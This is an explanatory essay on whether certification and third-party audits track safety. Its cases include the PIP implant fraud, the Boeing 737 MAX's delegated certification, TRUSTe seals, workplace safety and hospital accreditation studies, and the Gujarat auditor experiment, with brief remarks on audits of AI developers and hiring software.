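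The French medicines agency exposed the fraud when it inspected PIP in March 2010. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* reports that the implants had an abnormal rupture rate and that PIP had used the home-made gel to save money. The company went into liquidation two weeks after the inspection, and a court later convicted its managers of aggravated deception and fraud. The French health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because the gel could cause inflammation and the implants could rupture early.

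TÜV Rheinland argued in court that the rupture rate was about 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, similar to other manufacturers' rates, and rose only at the end of 2009. If that is right, counting ruptures would have given little warning during most of the fraud, whereas the purchasing records contained a clear warning by 2004.

Nobody has an exact count of the women affected. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*, a lawyer for the victims put the number at 400,000 worldwide. In one set of cases, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence accepted 13,456 claimants and rejected another 6,205 because their documents did not establish that they had the certified model (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). Each successful claimant received a provisional €3,000 for anxiety, or about €40 million in total. The victims had good reason to pursue the certifier because PIP's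 insurance was capped at €3 million, about €460 per victim according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*, a French legal article.

### When a certifier has to investigate

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the company would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Two German courts rejected her claim, and Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required.

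In its 2017 *Schmitt* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. But the body did have a "duty to be alert", which meant that if evidence indicated a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that national law determines when patients can claim compensation from them.

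Under the ruling, a certifier has to investigate only when it has evidence of a problem, so it may prefer not to look for any. If TÜV Rheinland had no duty to read the purchasing records, it could overlook the missing gel without breaking the rules.

French judges avoided this problem by finding that the auditors had already had access to the evidence. The auditors told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of a surveillance audit, and they had checked PIP's purchasing department at audits between 2004 and 2009. This differs from the German case, where the facts were that TÜV Rheinland had never inspected business records.

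The French courts took ten years to settle whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), a commercial court in Toulon found the company liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed this decision, and the Cour de cassation overturned the reversal in 2018. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that the company had failed in its duties of control, caution and vigilance. The lack of any gel purchases in 2004 was an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the gel only when they knew that auditors were coming. Asking Nusil about its deliveries would also have exposed it.

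TÜV Rheinland objected that this check was harder than it sounded, because its auditors would have had to pick out one gel from the many materials PIP bought, work out how much the certified implants needed, and allow for existing stock and cancelled orders. This is a fair objection to checking every material at every audit, and it might excuse missing a small shortfall, but it is much less convincing for a year in which a manufacturer bought none of its main ingredient.

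A second judgment from the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), criticises the French TÜV group company that took part in the audits as a subcontractor. Its auditors had noticed serious and recurring departures from the approved procedures for sterilisation, safety reporting and complaints, but they played these down, recommended keeping the certificate, and grew closer to PIP. The court also allowed claims from women outside the EU, reasoning that people there trust the CE marking too.

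The two judgments did not settle the amount of compensation. One appeal court had held the certifier responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began, and another only from September 2006, although the purchasing records were suspicious earlier. The Cour de cassation found both decisions self-contradictory and sent the first case to the appeal court in Lyon. It said the auditors should have noticed the discrepancy at the audit of 24 to 26 November 2004, for example.

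### Stricter inspections after PIP

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, makes some of these optional checks mandatory. Notified bodies must audit a manufacturer at least once a year. At least once every five years, they must also visit unannounced and test samples of its products. For the highest-risk devices, they must check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials bought match the number of finished products. A lead auditor should generally not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. When the European Commission recommended unannounced visits in 2013, it noted that there was no established practice for them.

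Comparing quantities may be the most valuable change, because an auditor who did so in November 2004 would have found that the approved gel was missing. A surprise visit every five years could still leave a fraud undetected for most of that time. A more careful fraudster could also invent purchases of the approved material, which auditors would discover only by asking the supplier or testing the product. The manufacturer also still chooses and pays its notified body. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) warns certifiers that the duties the French court set out add to those in the Regulation.

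### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA certifies the design of every American airliner but delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's staff. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives verify compliance on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. Delegation is practical because the agency has far fewer engineers than the industry and Boeing's staff know the aircraft best. But the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff in 2020, cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure" and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it.

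The 737 MAX was the latest version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, so Boeing applied to amend the existing certificate. Its new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which affected how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS acted without a command from the pilots and relied on one of two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down during normal flight, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

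Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly notice and counteract any malfunction, even though most did not know that MCAS existed. Federal guidance allows pilots four seconds to respond to such a malfunction. The table, based on the House report, shows what Boeing learned about MCAS and how little of it reached the FAA.

| Date | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took over 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic" | Four authorised representatives knew, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency |
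| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, to avoid a "greater certification and training impact" | The committee has no evidence that the representative who agreed told the agency |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful MCAS | Hours later, officials unaware of the redesign agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data | The representative did not tell the agency |

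In March 2016, Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in one activation, rather than 0.6, and operate at low speeds. Boeing made the change to meet the FAA's requirements for how an aircraft behaves close to a stall. The company did not re-evaluate the redesigned system or analyse what would happen if one or more of its parts failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond.

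Courthouse News reports that FAA employees involved in flight tests knew about the redesign, but that certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training told the Department of Transportation's inspector general that they did not.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX bound for Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day, the same aircraft flew as flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

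Boeing's assumption had some basis, since the pilots on the earlier flight did overcome MCAS, but only after a third person, who was not flying the aircraft, saw what was wrong. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors might also have helped. It was part of the certified design but did not work on most of the fleet, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft after discovering the fault.

After the crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 shortly after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within about six minutes, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had already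 acted.

Boeing then redesigned MCAS so that a single sensor could no longer trigger it and it could not activate repeatedly, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020). The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

### The 2020 reform and its results

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but restricted it. The FAA must approve the employees whom a manufacturer appoints as the agency's authorised representatives, and supervisors who interfere with them can be fined. The FAA may not delegate certain safety findings until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose critical information about systems like MCAS. The committee's leaders, DeFazio and Larsen, say that the Act also gave the FAA more ways to punish manufacturers whose aircraft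 depart from the approved design, as the aircraft without a working sensor alert had.

The results so far are mixed. The Department of Transportation OIG's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, made 14 recommendations, two of which are still listed as open. One of those two is for the FAA to update its rule on changes to existing aircraft so that it deals properly with new technology, the gap that allowed MCAS through certification. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had made it harder to interfere with its authorised representatives, but that there were still opportunities for retaliation, for example through decisions on pay.

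The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times while the agency was recertifying the aircraft. HSToday reports that a later inspector general's review found that the FAA still lacked measured data on how pilots react. Without such data, officials can ask a manufacturer to justify its assumption about reaction times but have little to check it against.

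In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. Nobody died. The failure was in manufacturing and the FAA's oversight of it, so it is little evidence of whether the Act has improved how designs are certified. A new system as important as MCAS will be a better test, but the public may not learn how well the FAA examined it unless something goes wrong.

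### Four causes of failure

The manufacturer's deceit explains how the PIP fraud began, but not why it lasted more than seven years. Boeing also admitted, in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. But the House Transportation Committee acknowledges that Boeing had no obligation to share the 10-second test result. A duty to disclose that result might have brought it to the FAA, while harsher penalties for lying would not have.

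A standard can also fail to require the right checks. The 1993 directive made auditors examine PIP's quality system but did not require anyone to check what was inside the implants. In the United States, the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify which changes to an older aircraft were significant. According to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the agency did not focus on it.

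American politicians drew different conclusions from this. The Democratic staff wrote that two deadly crashes of a "compliant airplane" proved the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. The committee's senior Republicans, quoted in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, stressed that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions needed re-evaluation. The Republican reading fits the error about reaction times but does not explain why concerns raised by Boeing's representatives never reached the agency.

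Those concerns point to the assessor's dependence on the manufacturer. Boeing employed the authorised representatives, and PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland. Investigators did not establish in either case that money changed a particular decision. Independence alone would not have been enough at the FAA, because an independent engineer who did not know about the 2016 redesign could not have objected to it.

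That redesign is the clearest example of a change that nobody reassessed. Even if everyone at Boeing had been honest, the old analysis would have described a much weaker system than the one on the aircraft. A rule requiring a new failure analysis whenever software gained more control over an aircraft could have exposed the reliance on a single sensor. PIP also changed its approved design when it switched to another gel, but it hid the change, so a duty to report changes would have achieved little, and only an outside check of the materials could have revealed the switch.

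### How much credit certification deserves

Most certified aircraft never have a fatal accident, and flying has become much safer. Barnett and Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes. Between 1968 and 1977, one died for every 350,000 boardings, nearly 40 times the later rate.

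Certification has probably helped make flying safer, because investigators publish the causes of crashes and regulators can write the lessons into the requirements for new designs. Studies of failures leave out the dangerous designs that certifiers rejected or made companies correct, and nobody knows how many there were. Two failures, however serious, cannot establish that a certification system does more harm than good.

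But it is hard to say how much certification contributed to the low death rate. Every modern airliner has a certificate, so researchers have no uncertified ones to compare them with. Over the same decades, engines became more reliable, pilots began to train in realistic simulators, and air traffic control improved. Airlines also report minor incidents, and authorities can ground an entire fleet, as they did with the 737 MAX. The low death rate is therefore good evidence that the whole system works, but only weak evidence of what certification would achieve alone.

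## Studies that measured whether certification tracks safety

Researchers can compare certified and uncertified factories, websites and hospitals, but not modern airliners, which are all certified. The results of these comparisons seem to conflict. Certified American workplaces had fewer injuries than similar uncertified ones, accredited hospitals had about the same death rates as other hospitals, and websites with a well-known trust seal were worse than websites without it.

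### How much a certificate should change a buyer's mind

Let c mean that a firm holds a certificate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a certified firm is safe is

P(safe | c) = P(c | safe)P(safe) / [P(c | safe)P(safe) + P(c | unsafe)P(unsafe)].

Here P(safe) is the share of firms that are safe, and P(c | safe) is the share of safe firms that hold the certificate. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, rearranges the formula to show that a certificate is evidence of safety only if a larger share of safe firms than of unsafe firms hold it. Whether that is true depends on which firms apply as well as how strict the assessor is.

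Suppose 800 of 1,000 firms are safe, and 30% of the safe firms apply for a certificate. The assessor passes 95% of safe applicants and 50% of unsafe ones. The table shows what happens as unsafe firms become more likely to apply.

| Share of unsafe firms that apply | Safe firms certified | Unsafe firms certified | Chance that a certified firm is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 228 | 10 | 96% |
| 30% | 228 | 30 | 88% |
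| 57% | 228 | 57 | 80% |
| 90% | 228 | 90 | 72% |

The assessor is equally strict in every row. But once 57% of unsafe firms apply, 80% of certified firms are safe, the same share as among all firms, so a buyer learns nothing from the certificate. If more unsafe firms apply, a certified firm is less likely to be safe than one picked at random. Unsafe firms may well be more eager to apply, since a firm that customers already trust gains little from certification.

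### Websites with a seal of trust

Edelman found this pattern among websites. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to sites for up to $7,999 a year, and companies such as Microsoft and eBay displayed them. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, used that company's data to judge which sites deserved trust. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages each address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

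The sample contained about 529,000 of the most popular sites. Of the 924 with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. Among untrustworthy sites, 0.38% held the seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy sites. The difference was smaller but still statistically significant among sites that collected email addresses or offered downloads, which had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman reported the same main finding in a journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (2011).

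TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion and described its process as rigorous. It said that, on average, 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and that every certified site had to change something first. These figures do not answer the criticism because they do not show whether the rejected applicants were the dangerous ones. TRUSTe had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without requiring any member to change its practices.

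A fairer defence is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe had never promised. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send. When testers gave one email address to Maxmoolah.com, a certified site, they received 485 emails a week, and the site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses. A site could therefore follow the rules and still do what users hoped the seal would protect them from.

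Of the 287 sites in the sample certified by TRUSTe's rival BBBOnLine, three (1%) were untrustworthy, a lower rate than TRUSTe's. About seven would have been untrustworthy at the average rate, a gap that chance could explain. Among sites with email forms or downloads, the estimate linked the BBBOnLine seal to a higher chance of being untrustworthy. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' own assessments. BBBOnLine later closed the scheme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

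TRUSTe's members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. By Edelman's measure, none of its first 28 members was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members were in January 2006. Edelman had to apply recent test results to old membership lists, so the trend is approximate. One explanation is that users learn slowly. If careful companies join first and give the seal a good name, less careful ones can profit from it until users notice.

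### Telling selection from effect

Certified firms can differ in safety from uncertified ones for two reasons. One is selection, where the firms that seek certification were already safer or, in TRUSTe's case, less safe. The other is an effect of certification itself, where a firm becomes safer because, for instance, an auditor finds a hazard and the firm removes it. A buyer choosing between suppliers can benefit from either. A government that makes certification compulsory can rely only on the effect, because careless firms then have to apply too.

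Comparing certified and uncertified firms at a single moment cannot separate the effect of certification from existing differences between firms that seek it and firms that don't. This is why the Cyber Essentials insurance figures are hard to interpret. Researchers can match each certified firm with uncertified firms of similar size in the same industry, but the matched firms may still differ in ways the researchers do not observe, such as how much their managers care about safety.

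Comparing how injury rates change in certified and uncertified factories, a method called difference-in-differences, is better than comparing the rates only after certification. Suppose certified factories went from 8 injuries per 100 workers before certification to 5 afterwards, while uncertified factories went from 10 to 9. The certified factories end up with 4 fewer injuries per 100 workers, but they already had 2 fewer at the start. Their rate fell by 3 and the other factories' rate fell by 1, so the estimated effect of certification is a reduction of 2 injuries per 100 workers.

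This estimate assumes that both groups would have improved equally without certification. The assumption fails if a new manager applies for the certificate and also reduces injuries in other ways. Random assignment avoids the problem because chance decides which firms take part. It is the most reliable way to isolate an effect, but governments and certifiers rarely allow it.

### Management standards and injuries at work

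The closest evidence on ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, comes from studies of older management standards. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied ISO 9001, the quality management standard, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Injury rates fell slightly at companies that adopted the standard, but total injury costs did not. This may mean that only minor injuries became rarer.

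The purpose of ISO 9001 is consistent quality, so any effect on injuries would have been a by-product. The companies that adopted it were also far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster. The standard may have helped them, but they may also have been better managed from the start in ways the matching missed.

OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of today's ISO 45001, is a fairer test because it covers the management of workplace safety itself. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with official US injury data. They found that the standard attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Using matching and difference-in-differences, they also estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%.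 BSI, which sells certification, says the study included roughly 300 certified workplaces and treats the result as conclusive proof.

A larger Danish study published in the same year suggests otherwise. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety management with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not. Two years before certification, the adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower (a ratio of 0.86). Three years after certification, it was 15% lower (a ratio of 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.97). A further 20% fall would have brought the ratio to about 0.69, below that range. The researchers also found no improvement in the wider category of all reportable accidents.

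The Danish result does not completely rule out an effect. Companies often need a long time to prepare for certification, and the adopters may have removed hazards before the auditor arrived. To test this, researchers would need accident records from before each company decided to apply.

In both studies, workplaces that were already safer were more likely to get OHSAS 18001 certification. A buyer can therefore treat the certificate as a sign of somewhat better than average safety. It is still unclear whether a government would prevent injuries by requiring every company to have one.

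### Hospital accreditation and deaths

American hospitals that want payment from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, can pay a private body to accredit them or undergo inspection by a state agency. Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-inspected ones, using about 4.2 million admissions. They adjusted for patients' age and illnesses and for hospital type.

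| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmission within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmission within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality, which is slightly stronger than their data support. Accredited hospitals had about 4 fewer deaths per 1,000 medical patients, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 8. This difference missed their threshold for significance only because they had made it stricter to account for testing several outcomes. But the difference could also reflect selection, because accredited hospitals tend to be larger and may have more money.

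The study also compares two kinds of inspection. State agencies visit unannounced every year, while accrediting bodies must inspect at least once every three years. If both save lives equally well, the death rates will be the same. The results therefore give patients little reason to prefer an accredited hospital, but they do not show what would happen if nobody inspected hospitals.

Pellegrini (2019) objected that researchers should focus on the outcomes accreditation is meant to improve, and cited a count of 170 articles with statistical analysis. Of these, 135 favoured accreditation or certification and only four were negative. Such a count treats weak and strong studies alike, and much of the literature measures procedures instead of patients' health. For example, *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) used 16 measures of the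 quality of care. Four of its five authors worked for the Joint Commission, the largest accrediting body. Lam and colleagues describe the advantage it found for accredited hospitals as marginal.

The evidence on patients' health is more mixed. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes; 15 reported a benefit and five did not. The comparative studies that found lower mortality all covered either the Joint Commission's scheme or a Danish one, and several of them compared hospitals that followed the accreditation standards closely with those that followed them poorly. Such comparisons are useful evidence about the standards, but they do not show that accrediting a hospital makes it follow them.

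Results from other countries also differ. In South Korea, *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* found that heart attack patients were somewhat less likely to die in accredited hospitals, but their stays were no shorter. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* followed hospitals over time, which protects better against selection bias. It found no significant overall improvement after accreditation, and deaths rose. Accredited hospitals may have started to receive sicker patients, but that would not fully explain why deaths from heart attacks also rose.

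*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared deaths among patients admitted while Joint Commission inspectors were visiting with deaths among patients admitted to the same hospitals in other weeks. Hospitals cannot choose the week of an unannounced visit, so this comparison avoids much of the selection problem. According to Lam and colleagues' summary, mortality was lower during the inspection week and then returned to its earlier level. Inspectors can evidently change how a hospital works while they are there.

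### The Gujarat experiment

Unlike these studies, an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what happens when someone changes how auditors are chosen and paid. Highly polluting factories there had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the system already barred audit firms from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports.

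Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator and randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a reformed system for two years. It had four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers chose an auditor for each factory at random.
2. **Fixed pay from a central fund.** Auditors received 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit whatever they reported. Other factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than the estimated cost of taking the measurements.
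3. **Repeat measurements.** Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, without telling anyone in advance which ones.
4. **A bonus for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

The researchers also repeated measurements at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for soot and dust, most of them only just. The repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The reform reduced such false reports by about 80%.

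The reform made audits more informative. Under the old system, about 56% of readings met the limit, but auditors reported that 84% did, so a report of compliance was correct at most about two-thirds of the time (56/84). Under the reform, about 62% met the limit and auditors reported that 67% did, so a report of compliance could be correct up to 92% of the time.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the reformed factories. This makes it unlikely that the reform merely attracted more honest firms. The reform also reduced pollution, which was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories than at the others about six months after the last audits.

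The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. More accurate audits changed behaviour mainly where factories expected the regulator to act on them.

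A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group also contributed to the result. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have learned to collude with the colleges that checked them.

The design also cannot separate the effects of the reform's four parts. Auditors' reported pollution levels rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. Since every factory in the study had to have an audit, the experiment measures the benefit of improving audits rather than the benefit of requiring them.

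### Why the results differ

The table compares the schemes on what assessors checked, who paid them and whether anyone else checked the result.

| Scheme | What assessors checked | Who paid | Outside check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | Mainly privacy policies and sites' own statements | The website | Complaints from users |
| ISO 9001 and OHSAS 18001 | How a company manages quality or safety | The company | None routinely |
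| Hospital accreditation | Mainly facilities and procedures | The hospital | Medicare's records of deaths and readmissions, separate from the inspection |
| Gujarat, old system | Pollution | The factory | Rarely any |
| Gujarat, reformed | Pollution | A central fund | Repeats of 20% of readings |

The pattern depends partly on what assessors check. A privacy policy has little to do with spyware, and ISO 9001 relates only indirectly to injuries, which helps explain why neither certificate was strong evidence of safety. OHSAS 18001 addresses injuries directly and has the best results of the management standards. But measuring the right thing is not enough, since auditors under Gujarat's old system were supposed to measure pollution itself and many apparently made up their readings.

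The certified organisation paid in all the other schemes, so who pays cannot explain the differences between them. BBBOnLine charged its members nearly as much as TRUSTe did and still had fewer bad sites. Payment probably matters most when nobody repeats the assessor's work, because lenient assessors can then win customers at little risk, as Gujarat's auditors did. Paying those auditors more would not have solved this on its own, because they could have taken the money and kept inventing readings.

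The Illinois audits of frontier AI developers share only one feature with the Gujarat reform, which is that the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The Illinois law does not provide for a second team to repeat a sample of the auditor's work. There are also too few frontier developers to run an experiment like Gujarat's.

Hiring software would be easier to study. Many employers in New York City need a yearly bias audit of this software, and a second auditor could recalculate the results from the same data. The city could randomly assign auditors to half the employers, pay those auditors from a common fund and recheck a fifth of their reports. Researchers could then measure whether the audits became more accurate and whether the software treated applicants more fairly.
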